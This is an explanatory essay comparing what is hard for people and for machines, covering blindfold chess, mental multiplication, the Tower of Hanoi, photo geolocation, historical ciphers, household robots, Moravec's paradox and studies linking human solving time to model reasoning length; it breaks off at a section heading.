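Even strong human players make illegal moves in blindfold chess. Timur Gareyev announced several in one game of his record display, and FIDE's rules for the Beijing event included a procedure for them.

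Gareyev was playing 48 games at once, though, and Carlsen made no illegal moves in his three games. A fair comparison would give people and models the same single game and the same information, and count the illegal moves. Comparing a model that gets only the moves with a person who can see the pieces confuses the difference between people and machines with the difference between playing with and without a board.

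### Lists, written boards and programs

Language models playing without a board make few illegal moves when they are given a list of the legal ones. In ChessArena's blindfold test, the list raised every model's legal-move rate to about 95% or more, and it more than doubled DeepSeek-R1's. With the list, GPT-4.1 had about the same rating in blindfold games (1699) as in games with the board (1686).

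The *ChessBench* summary reports a similar improvement for a version of Claude Opus, which went from 8% to 73% legal moves when it was given a list of the legal moves to choose from. The summary treats this as confirmation that the model had failed to keep track of the board, but that doesn't follow. The list spares the model from both working out the position and applying the rules to it, so the improvement could come from either. The model also has a problem unrelated to chess, since it still gave an illegal move 27% of the time when it only had to copy a move from the list.

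Giving models a list of moves to pick from can make them choose worse moves. When Liu and colleagues gave models puzzles with the board shown, GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% without the list but only 7.2% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 19.9% to 14.0%. They noticed that some models stopped analysing once they had the list. In one position, Qwen3 replied immediately when it had the list, but compared five candidate moves when it didn't. In Kolasani and colleagues' test, o4-mini also scored somewhat better without the list, but Grok 3 Mini scored much worse without it.

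A written board helps a model track the position, but the model still has to apply the rules. When the test supplies a new FEN line every turn, the position is always correct, so a mistake on one turn doesn't carry over to the next. A model that writes the board itself still has only the moves to work from. The reasoning models in ChessArena's Blindfold mode were free to write out the board, but most did it badly.

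Training can also improve the legal-move rate. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on chess discussions and analysed positions, and then rewarded it for legal and strong moves. When the model was shown the board but no list of legal moves, its legal-move rate rose from 9.8% before training to 87.6% after. A general-purpose model may therefore score low more because it has had little chess practice than because a model of its size can't learn to do better.

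A code tool changes the task most. A model that can run programs can load a chess library such as python-chess, enter the moves, and read off the exact position and all the legal moves. The library then tracks the position, as it would in a chess engine, and the model only has to enter the moves correctly. The model could also run Stockfish and copy its answer, in which case the game would not test the model's own chess skill.

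If no chess library is available, the model has to write the program itself, which can also go wrong. Sakana AI gave five systems one attempt each to write a Rubik's cube solver using only Python's standard library. Such a program, like a chess program, has to update a stored state after every move. Fugu, a slower version called Fugu-Ultra and one rival model wrote programs that solved all 300 test cubes. The other two models' programs crashed before solving any. A faulty chess program might be harder to spot. If it mishandled en passant, for example, it would track most games correctly and fail only when someone played that move.

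## Which other tasks separate people from machines?

Blindfold chess is one of several feats that look extraordinary in a person and routine in a machine. As with blindfold chess, how hard most of these feats are for a machine depends on whether it is an ordinary program or a language model.

### Multiplying long numbers

In December 2024 Aaryan Shukla, a 14-year-old from India, multiplied ten pairs of eight-digit numbers in his head in 2 minutes 35.41 seconds, or about 15.5 seconds a pair, according to Guinness World Records' *Fastest time to mentally multiply two 8-digit numbers (set of 10)*. Live Science's *14-year-old known as 'the human calculator' breaks 6 math world records* reports that he broke all six records in a single day. *Memory and Mental Calculation World Records* gives his time as 2:25.4. Under the rules it lists, a computer picks the numbers at random, contestants may write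 down only the answers, and one wrong answer invalidates the attempt. In 2006 the record was 13 minutes.

Long multiplication of two eight-digit numbers takes 8 × 8 = 64 products of single digits, so Shukla did the equivalent of one product every quarter of a second. The 19th-century German calculator Zacharias Dase took 54 seconds to multiply one such pair, six minutes for two 20-digit numbers and 8¾ hours for two 100-digit numbers. That is a little under a second per product for the two shorter tasks and over three seconds for the longest.

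In 1980 Shakuntala Devi of India reportedly multiplied two 13-digit numbers in 28 seconds. Guinness accepted the record but later added that some experts didn't believe it, because it was so far beyond what anyone else had done. One of Devi's numbers ended in 0, which leaves 156 single-digit products at about 0.18 seconds each. Shukla's time makes hers less of an outlier than it was in 1980, though longer numbers are harder to keep in mind.

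An ordinary program multiplies two eight-digit numbers with a single processor instruction, which takes about a billionth of a second. Longer numbers don't fit in one instruction, so the program has to split them up. A program that doesn't split them can get the answer wrong, as happened in an informal test of language models.

That test, *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), asked 67 models for seven products, from 12 × 12 up to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In May 2025 no model got credit for the last one. But sanand0 had computed the expected answer in JavaScript, which rounded the 18-digit product because its ordinary numbers are exact only to about 16 digits. A model with the right answer could therefore have been marked wrong. In June 2026, with the answer corrected, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all seven products right five times out of five.

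The models could easily have seen these numbers before, since their digits run in sequence and products of such numbers are common on the web. Some models also wrote out their work, which Shukla couldn't do. One of them replaced 8,901,234 with 9,000,000 − 98,766 to simplify the calculation.

Models that must answer immediately do much worse. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small models 16,991 multiplication problems and cut off each answer after ten tokens. One of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got 66.6% right when neither number had more than two digits, but only 26.5% when both had three. The models did better on problems without carrying.

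Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were usually close, off by 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit still matched the correct one in being odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with 44.4% for random errors. This suggests that the network represents several rough facts about a number, such as its size and whether a digit is odd, but doesn't always combine them into the exact answer. The pattern was much weaker in two related models and absent in the other two.

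### Why networks struggle to learn multiplication

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied the problem with two four-digit numbers. Number the digits of each from the right, starting at 0, and call them aᵢ and bⱼ. The products that belong in column k of the answer add up to

sₖ = Σ aᵢbⱼ, over all pairs with i + j = k.

If rₖ₋₁ is the carry from the column to the right, the answer's digit is the last digit of sₖ + rₖ₋₁, and the rest is carried to the left. For 12 × 34:

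| Column | Products | Plus carry | Digit | Carry to the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The answer is 408. With four-digit numbers, the middle column has four products plus a carry that depends on six more. The network has to combine all ten to produce one digit.

Bai and colleagues trained a small two-layer transformer on problems and answers alone. It got less than 1% of answers right, as did a twelve-layer one. Both learned the two rightmost digits of the answer and the leftmost, then one more, but never the four in between. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a larger model, with two billion parameters, reached 95% when trained the same way.

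They then trained the two-layer network on examples that at first included the working, such as 48 + 360 for 12 × 34. They removed a little more of the working at each stage until only the problem and the answer remained. This network got every answer right. Its first layer multiplied pairs of digits and stored the results at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer looked up the results it needed for each digit of the answer.

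The small transformer could therefore do the calculation, but ordinary training hadn't taught it the method. Bai and colleagues also taught it without written working, by training it to predict the total in each column (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) as well. This version reached 99% accuracy, according to the University of Chicago, where some of the researchers work.

Bai and colleagues blame long-range dependency, the need to combine digits that are far apart in the text. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) disputes this. In long multiplication as taught in school, each step uses only two digits and a carry, so the distance comes from how the problem is laid out, not from multiplication itself.

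The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a child doing long multiplication has paper, and the layout puts the right digits next to each other, while Bai and colleagues' network had to produce the answer from a single line of text. The theorem about fixed layers that applies to chess moves doesn't explain the network's failure, because multiplication is in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve.

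### Drawing a city from memory

The British artist Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot panorama of New York after a 20-minute helicopter flight. Expertium includes this among the feats that look like magic, and writes that Wiltshire got the number of windows and floors right in every building. The drawing is remarkable even if some of the windows are wrong, but Expertium doesn't describe any check of that claim, which would require comparing the drawing with photographs of many buildings.

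The feat has two parts: remembering what the city looked like and combining those views into one drawing. A camera can record the views. Twenty minutes of video at five million bits a second takes 750 megabytes, which fits on a phone, and the last frame is as sharp as the first.

A video isn't a panorama, though. The helicopter moves, so nearby buildings shift against distant ones and hide different parts of them in each frame. A program can use this shift to work out the shape of the city:

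1. It picks out distinctive points, such as the corner of a roof, and finds the same points in other frames.
2. From the way all the points move, it calculates where the camera was for each frame.
3. It then calculates how far away each point is. If the camera moves sideways by B metres and a point shifts by d pixels, the distance is fB/d, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000 and B = 50, a building that shifts 50 pixels is 1,000 metres away, and one that shifts 25 pixels is 2,000 metres away.
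4. It builds a three-dimensional model, chooses a viewpoint and draws the visible edges.

Engineers have used software of this kind for years to model cities from aerial pictures. It has trouble with reflective glass and can't recover anything the pictures don't show. This part of the task became easy for computers only because people spent decades working out how to do it.

In the comments under Expertium's post, someone asked whether a computer could do this. Bunthut replied that panoramic photography already does a simple version, and that ordinary people can do everything except the remembering. The second claim is too hasty, because although most people could trace a photograph, few could combine hundreds of views into one consistent drawing, even with the video in front of them.

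A language model without tools is badly suited to the task. One that can make pictures might produce a convincing picture of New York from its training data, but the buildings could have the wrong number of floors. Models that accept images also count poorly. In an early round of *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual abilities, every model failed the same 61.8% of the counting questions.

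### The Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

Before the largest disc can move, all the others have to be on the spare peg. Afterwards, they have to move again, on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves for n discs, then

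M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1,

and since one disc takes one move, M(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three discs take 7 moves, ten take 1,023 and twenty take 1,048,575.

People don't need a good memory to solve the Tower of Hanoi, because the discs show the current state. They can also follow a simple rule: move the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction, then make the only legal move that doesn't involve it, and repeat. At one move a second, ten discs would take 17 minutes and twenty would take 12 days without a break. A program of a few lines can generate the moves for twenty discs in about a second.

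In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to write out every move of the puzzle (*The Illusion of Thinking*). The models solved small puzzles but failed completely by about ten discs, even when the prompt included the procedure. The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the size at which they failed.

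Critics replied that the test had measured how much a model could write. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out that some models had written that they were cutting the list short to save space. When models were asked for a program that solves the 15-disc puzzle, they wrote a correct one. Lawsen later described the reply as a joke that contained mistakes, but many people took up the argument about output limits.

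That argument explains only some of the failures. The models could use about 64,000 tokens. At roughly ten tokens a move, listing the moves takes about 41,000 tokens for twelve discs and 82,000 for thirteen, so no model could have listed them all for thirteen. But the models also failed with ten discs, which take only about 10,000 tokens. Small errors are a likelier cause, since a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has only a 36% chance of getting all 1,023 moves for ten discs right.

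Later that year a system built from language models solved the puzzle with twenty discs. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave each move to a fresh call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The prompt contained the current arrangement of the discs, the previous move and the simple rule. The model returned the next move and the new arrangement. The system repeated each call until one answer had appeared three more times than any other, and threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format.

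Voting makes errors extremely rare if they are independent. Suppose a single call is wrong with probability q = 0.002. The chance that a wrong answer gets three votes ahead first is then at most about

(q / (1 − q))³ ≈ 8 × 10⁻⁹.

Over 1,048,575 moves, that gives less than a 1% chance of even one mistake. Voting wouldn't help if the model made the same mistake every time it saw a particular arrangement.

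The result shows that a language model's errors don't have to add up over a long task. But the model didn't have to plan the solution or keep track of a million moves, because people had divided up the task and supplied the rule, and an ordinary program passed the current state to each call. This is like giving a model a new FEN line on every turn of a chess game.

### Locating photographs

In the online game GeoGuessr, players see a street-level photograph and guess its location. Trevor Rainbolt became famous for doing this very quickly. Expertium describes a video in which Rainbolt identifies Indonesia from a picture of blue sky and Jordan from a piece of pavement. Expertium also writes that Rainbolt can name the country in a photograph after seeing it for a tenth of a second.

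A commenter on the post called the video "heavily cherry-picked" and recommended Rainbolt's second channel as a better guide. The commenter said that Rainbolt is very good at instant guesses but dozens of players are better overall, and that Rainbolt credits the skill mostly to practice.

Highlight videos include only selected successes, so they can't show how often Rainbolt guesses correctly. Someone who correctly guessed the country from a picture of blue sky 2% of the time would have about ten successes after 500 attempts, enough for an astonishing video. Rainbolt's actual success rate may be far higher, but the average score over many ordinary rounds is better evidence than a collection of highlights.

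Unlike multiplication, working out where a photograph was taken was never trivial for computers. Storing every published street-level image would let a program find exact matches, but not locate a new photograph. For that, it has to recognize how road markings, plants, utility poles and house styles differ from place to place. Nobody could write all those differences down as rules, so the program has to be trained on a large number of pictures.

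In *PIGEON*, Haas, Skreta and colleagues (2023) trained a specialised network on photographs from about 100,000 GeoGuessr locations. It placed more than 40% of its guesses within 25 kilometres of the correct location and won all six of its matches against Rainbolt.

General-purpose models were close behind two years later. According to one of the comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4,085 points in mid-2025 on GeoBench, a public ranking of language models at this game. The commenter thought that matching Rainbolt at Rainbolt's best would take 4,700 to 4,800. On a world map, the score for a guess d kilometres off is approximately

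5,000 × e^(−d/1,492).

A guess about 300 kilometres off scores 4,085, and one 60 to 90 kilometres off scores 4,700 to 4,800. Google has since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with stronger models, so the comparison is out of date. The commenter also said that language models couldn't identify a country from its pavement alone, but this was an impression rather than a test result.

### Old ciphers

In autumn 2026 people used general-purpose AI models to solve dozens of historical ciphers. AFP's *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church decoded an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had solved most of the list since mid-September.

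Ordinary programs have helped codebreakers for decades, but raw speed isn't enough. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶. Trying them all at a billion keys a second would take over 12 billion years. A better program starts with a random key, swaps two letters, and keeps the change if the decoded text looks more like language. It repeats this until the text is readable, often within seconds.

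The program works only if someone has already identified the type of cipher and the language. Many historical ciphers also use separate symbols for syllables, names or whole words, and some symbols that mean nothing. Old spelling and copying errors make it harder to recognize a correct solution. A codebreaker needs to know what an officer in 1809 might have written about, and language models have been trained on a great deal of history in several languages.

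Human codebreakers had failed to solve these ciphers, but they may not have tried hard. Though some unsolved ciphers have defeated experts for generations, others have had little attention. Church and others also chose the ciphers and worked with the models, which can write and run search programs. The solutions are therefore evidence of what people can do with current AI rather than what a language model can do without tools.

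### Questions that are easy for people

Some tasks are easier for people than for machines, the reverse of blindfold chess. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One shows several mugs of coffee and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Of the 544 questions, 316 have images and 228 have only text (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

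The researchers tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model got credit for a family of questions only if it answered every variant correctly across repeated attempts, the same five averaged 85.8%, and the weakest models scored far lower.

Part of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time if its errors fell at random. The stricter score is still useful, because someone who relies on a model to check hundreds of photographs needs it to be right about all of them.

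Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from one that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. They also required that the failure look absurd for such a capable system. The exam is therefore a selected sample, like Rainbolt's video of highlights. It shows that strong models still make these mistakes, but not how often they make them on everyday questions.

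Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions had images. According to Rojas, errors about position, direction or path made up 31% and miscounted objects 23%. Longer reasoning helped much less with these questions than with text questions. This makes sense if the model misread the picture, since further reasoning won't correct a wrong count of mugs.

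Vision is also a weak point for models in other recent tests. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the causes of 8,573 failures that 24 models made on 522 visual tasks. Errors in perception caused 53% of the failures, failing to infer something that the picture only implied caused 41%, and errors in abstract reasoning caused 5%. When at least five models failed the same task, most of them usually failed for the same reason, so the weakness isn't limited to one company's models.

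In *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra was the best model overall and came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities, but it trailed Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max in perceiving colour. The best score for reading text in images was 45.3%, so these questions are much harder for models than those in *Humanity's First Exam*.

The gap between people and machines is closing on the easier questions. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that the leading models improved significantly over the previous six months. The company is offering prizes for new everyday questions that models still get wrong, which it will need as the old ones become too easy.

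### Housework

Most adults can clear a table or put away shopping in a kitchen they have never seen. No ordinary program can make a robot do this. A factory robot can repeat the same movement thousands of times, but only if every object is where the programmer expected it, and in a home the cups are in a different place every day.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge tested robots on 50 household tasks in a realistic simulation, many of them several minutes long. The organizers supplied 10,000 demonstrations in which people controlled the simulated robot. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the winning system, which scored 26%. The score included partial credit, for example for putting away two of three objects.

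People completed the tasks with the same simulated robot when they recorded the demonstrations, so its arms and cameras were good enough. The low score reflects how hard it was to control them. Real homes add problems that a simulation leaves out, such as the bending arm and slipping grip that made it hard for Kripner and Straka's robot to move a single chess king.

In late 2025, the best entry in a major robotics competition was still far from doing ordinary chores reliably, while language models were already solving difficult problems in mathematics. The competition result is a year old, and robots have probably improved since.

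### Several kinds of "easy for computers"

A processor can multiply because engineers built multiplication into it. The Tower of Hanoi is easy for a program because people know a short procedure that always works. Modelling a city from video also relies on known procedures, but they are much longer. A network can work out where a new photograph was taken only after learning from a large collection of others. Even 10,000 demonstrations were not enough for housework.

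| Task | People | Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying eight-digit numbers | About 15 seconds a pair for the record holder | One processor instruction | The best language models of 2026 can multiply numbers of this length, but small ones that answer at once often fail with three digits |
| Drawing a city after one flight | Wiltshire, from memory | A camera stores the views, and complex software turns them into a model | A language model can produce a plausible picture, but counts poorly |
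| Tower of Hanoi, 20 discs | Simple rule, but 12 days of moves | About a second | A language model solved it one move at a time, with a program passing on the state and counting votes |
| Locating a new photograph | Experts, after long practice | Can only look for a match among stored images | A specialised network beat Rainbolt in 2023, and language models were not far behind in 2025 |
| Solving historical ciphers | Many remained unsolved until 2026 | Fast, once someone identifies the cipher and language | Language models solved dozens, with people choosing the ciphers and guiding the work |
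| Everyday questions about pictures and text | Easy for most adults | No general method | The best language models get 96% to 98% right on one try, and 86% of families consistently |
| Household chores | Routine | Works only if nothing moves | The best system in a 2025 simulation scored 26%, with partial credit |

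## Why do human and machine difficulty differ?

In the 1980s several AI researchers noticed that computers did well at things people find intellectually demanding and badly at things small children do without thinking. This became known as Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave the best-known version in the 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, but difficult or impossible to give it "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility".

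Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought the explanation had to do with awareness. He wrote in 1986 that "we're least aware of what our minds do best". People notice the effort of long division but not the work of recognizing a friend's face. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker summed up the lesson of 35 years of AI research as "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard".

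Moravec compared two groups of skills as they stood in 1988, but Pinker's slogan sounds like a general rule that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. Today, people who mention Moravec's paradox usually mean the general rule.

### The evolutionary explanation

Moravec's explanation has three steps:

1. Natural selection preserves improvements, so the brain's machinery for an old skill should be very efficient. Seeing and moving have about a billion years of evolution behind them, but abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old.
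2. Old skills mostly work without conscious effort, so they feel easy.
3. A skill that feels easy may therefore be hard to copy, and a skill that feels hard need not be.

A skill's age can't be the whole explanation. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) points out that communication is an old skill too, yet computers exchange information much faster than people do. Erdil adds that a skill must also have made a large difference to survival and reproduction. Being good at communicating is of little use to an animal when those around it are bad at it, whereas seeing well helps regardless of what other animals can do.

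Erdil also argues that the paradox surprises people because they judge a skill's difficulty by how far the best are ahead of the rest. Nearly everyone is good at skills that natural selection has strongly favored, so walking looks easy and chess looks hard.

Evolution can't have stored these skills directly in the genes, though. The human genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which would take 100 terabytes to store at one byte each, more than 100,000 times as much. Erdil concludes that natural selection shaped the brain's layout and its way of learning, and that each person learns to see and walk from experience. A machine with a worse way of learning may still catch up if it gets far more data. That would explain why chatbots became fluent before robots became useful, since the web holds more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

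### Is the paradox true?

Nobody has ever tested Moravec's paradox as a general rule, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*. A test would need a fair sample of tasks. The usual examples are not a fair sample, because AI researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as picking next year's hit songs.

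Leaving out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, can create the paradox even when human and machine difficulty are uncorrelated. Suppose there are 100 tasks: 25 easy for both, 25 hard for both, 25 easy only for people and 25 easy only for machines. The correlation between human and machine difficulty is 0 across all 100 tasks, but −1 across the 50 that are easy for only one of the two. A list that contains mental multiplication, city panoramas and housework has the same problem, because people chose those examples for their contrast.

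The forum post *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic* raises the same objection and concludes that the two difficulties are mostly unrelated rather than opposite. It lists predicting how proteins fold among the tasks that are hard for both humans and machines. A commenter was already describing AlphaFold, a program that made its mistakes on proteins that were hard for everybody.

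Progress in computer vision has also weakened Moravec's paradox. Vision used to be a standard example of something machines couldn't do, but object recognition improved sharply around 2012, when researchers began training neural networks on graphics processors. Narayanan notes that the main ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec's book came out. Vision had looked harder than it was partly because computers were too slow. Vision still isn't solved, and misread pictures cause most of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*.

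Machines can now move around too. Driving takes both perception and movement, and Narayanan writes that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. Household robots are further behind, as the 26% score in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge shows.

Narayanan also doubts the other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which planned how to stack blocks. These programs worked only in closed domains, where somebody could write down all the rules. Legal and scientific reasoning also need common sense, which the paradox supposed to be hard for machines. In January 2026 Narayanan considered this open-ended reasoning still largely unsolved. That judgement has dated quickly, since by autumn people were using language models to solve historical ciphers, which takes informed guesses as well as calculation.

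### Four sources of difficulty

Moravec's paradox treats machines as a single group, so it can't explain why blindfold chess is trivial for Stockfish and hard for a language model. Separating four sources of difficulty helps explain this difference.

Memory capacity is how much a player can hold at once and recall unchanged. Most people can repeat about seven digits after hearing them once. Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, mention a test in which a language model called Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly. Other researchers had proposed Centaur as a model of human thinking, and Vankov and colleagues use the result to show how unlike a person it is.

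Brains are slow at serial steps, which are operations that have to happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. Erdil estimates that a connection between brain cells fires between 1 and 100 times a second, so a one-second thought has room for about a hundred steps in a row, while a processor can do billions in the same time. The brain compensates by using vast numbers of connections at once, which suits spotting a cat in a photograph much better than long multiplication.

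Some tasks also need knowledge that nobody can write down as rules, so a person or a network has to learn it from examples. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, nobody can list everything that makes a street look Indonesian, whereas the rules of chess fit on a few pages.

The last source of difficulty is the form of the input. Most people can multiply 347 by 6 on paper, but they would find it much harder to multiply CCCXLVII by VI without first converting the Roman numerals.

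The table applies these four sources to a single game of blindfold chess.

| Source of difficulty | Person | Chess engine | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | Severe for a beginner, but masters use chunks and templates | None, because a position takes 32 bytes | Small, because the earlier moves stay in its input |
| Serial steps | Small, because there is one update per move and time to make it | None, because 80 updates take almost no time | Severe if it must answer at once, less so if it can write out the position |
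| Learned knowledge | Years of chess | None for tracking the position, because a programmer supplied the rules | A great deal, because it learns even the rules from examples |
| Form of the input | Harder than a visible board | Ideal, because moves arrive as text | Readable, but the model has to work out the position from the moves |

Removing the board makes chess harder for people and language models for different reasons. A written list of the moves would help a person who had forgotten where a bishop went, but a language model already has that list and can still get the position wrong.

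In the third row, a language model is more like a person than an engine. Chess masters do badly with scattered pieces, and the networks in Walker and Lyons's test did worse in random games, because both rely on familiar patterns.

### The processor and the trained model

Language models fail at calculations that are trivial for the hardware they run on. Qwen3.5-2B, for example, got most three-digit multiplications wrong when it had to answer at once. The processor running it performs about two billion multiplications to produce each token, roughly one for each of the model's parameters.

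The processor and the trained model are two levels of description of the same machine, and they have different abilities. The processor multiplies the network's weights by its activations in an order that engineers fixed in advance. If a user asks for 347 × 586, the numbers enter as tokens, which the network turns into long lists of values. The processor doesn't multiply 347 by 586 directly, so the network can multiply them only by a method it learned in training. If the model can run a program, it can write the numbers into the code, and the processor then multiplies them directly.

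The human brain also performs far more operations than a person can direct toward arithmetic. Erdil estimates that it performs the equivalent of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as a high-end AI chip. Aaryan Shukla needed 15.5 seconds to multiply two eight-digit numbers. In that time, a brain in the middle of Erdil's range would perform more than 10¹⁶ operations, but Shukla produced only 64 single-digit products and their sum. He couldn't use his individual brain cells as a calculator, just as a language model can't use its processor as one.

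People and language models both struggle with long, exact calculations when they can't write anything down. Such a calculation produces many intermediate results, and each has to stay exact until a later step uses it. A person without paper forgets some of them, and a network that has to answer at once can run out of layers in which to use them. Writing out the steps helps with both problems.

Other shared weaknesses probably come from the training text. In the Wason selection task, a person sees four cards and must choose which to turn over to check a rule, such as "every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other." Most people choose wrongly, but they do better when the rule is realistic, such as one about who may drink alcohol. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* (2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and two other models of that period also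 did better with realistic rules. A processor handles both kinds of rule equally well, but the models learned from human writing, which includes far more about everyday rules than about vowels on cards.

### When the two difficulties agree

On some problems, human and machine difficulty rise and fall together. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025), people and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 worked on the same problems. The researchers timed the people and counted the tokens the model wrote before answering. They didn't time the model because its speed depends mostly on the hardware, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*.

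They used seven types of problem. The numbers below come from two later studies that reused the material. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) is the source for the first six types, and *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) is the source for the last.

| Type of problem | What the solver does | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | Works out a sum | 84 |
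| Arithmetic in words | The same, with the numbers spelled out | 84 |
| Syllogisms | Draws conclusions about groups, such as "all A are B" | 32 |
| Logical consistency | Judges whether statements can all be true | 20 |
| Relational reasoning | Infers that A is above C if A is above B and B is above C | 84 |
| Intuitive reasoning | Judges what caused what in a short story | 144 |
| ARC | Finds the rule that changes one coloured grid into another, and applies it | 400 |

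Within each type of problem, the model's token counts and people's solving times correlated at 0.57 on average, so one measure accounted for about a third of the variation in the other. Across the seven types, the correlation between average token count and average solving time was 0.97, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because it rests on only seven points. Arithmetic took the model the fewest tokens and people the least time, and ARC took the most of both.

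Hu and Wang left out ARC but found similar results on every other type for two of OpenAI's open models. The correlations within each type ranged from 0.24 to 0.91. They also compared pairs of arithmetic conditions in which one was harder for people, for instance because the sum involved carrying. The models wrote more for the harder condition in 47 of 48 comparisons.

These results are hard to reconcile with the general version of Moravec's paradox, under which the correlations should be negative. A commenter on the forum post about the paradox suggested that both could be true if people and machines find roughly the same problems harder within each kind of task, but people are better suited to some kinds of task and machines to others. For example, harder sums take longer for both a child and a reasoning model, even though the child can recognize a cup in a cluttered kitchen much more reliably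 than the model can multiply.

Correlations also don't measure how much time or money a task takes. The essay *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored about 92% on a public set of ARC puzzles, at about $2,900 a puzzle. Its author usually got the key idea in 5 to 10 seconds. Prices have fallen since, but a puzzle could then be fairly easy for a person and extremely expensive for a machine, even if the same puzzles were hardest for both.

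### Does the agreement mean that models think like people?

Vankov and colleagues object that a correlation doesn't show that a model needs its longer reasoning. They made one of the same OpenAI models write more, less or nothing before answering, and its accuracy hardly changed on five of the six types of problem. On 12 sums, it wrote about as much for one-digit numbers as for two-digit ones, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suspect that such models simply learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions.

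Earlier work described by Hu and Wang counts against that suspicion. In it, smaller models learned to copy the written reasoning of larger ones. If imitation were enough, the smaller models should have matched people about as well as the larger ones did, but their average correlation with people was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the larger models. The larger models had learned by trying problems and getting rewards for correct answers, so the match with people may depend on that kind of training.

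Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, tried a new kind of problem whose wording doesn't reveal its difficulty. In one example, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and "they had to make it seem like part of the act". The solver has to choose whether Alec jumped up in front of everyone or Alec's phone rang during a performance. The correct answer is the phone. For 160 such problems and 120 people, the correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 after Arthur corrected for text length.

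The models and the people also tended to get the same problems wrong. People's answers were right 82.5% of the time on problems where DeepSeek-R1 chose the right explanation, but 47.8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing, where it chose the wrong one. Some of this agreement may come from faulty problems, since an answer marked correct that most people and most models reject may not be the best one.

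Human and machine difficulty do not always match. In Wang's analysis of individual ARC puzzles, the correlations between them were only 0.16 to 0.30 for five reasoning models. This may be partly because people see coloured grids, while DeepSeek-R1 can read only text.

Wang also found that people and models behave differently when they fail. People's successful attempts at an ARC puzzle lasted about 27% longer than failed attempts at the same puzzle, perhaps because some people gave up early. Models wrote more before wrong answers than before right ones, and their failed attempts contained more phrases such as "wait" and "let me reconsider". Wang had only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the model results compare different models rather than repeated tries by the same one.

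Models can also use too much or too little reasoning for a problem. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the developers' own paper, reports that the model still overthinks simple questions. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* describes a test in which researchers joined two mathematics problems into one question. The reasoning should have been about as long as the total for the two problems solved separately, but none of the ten models matched that total.

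### Predicting new cases

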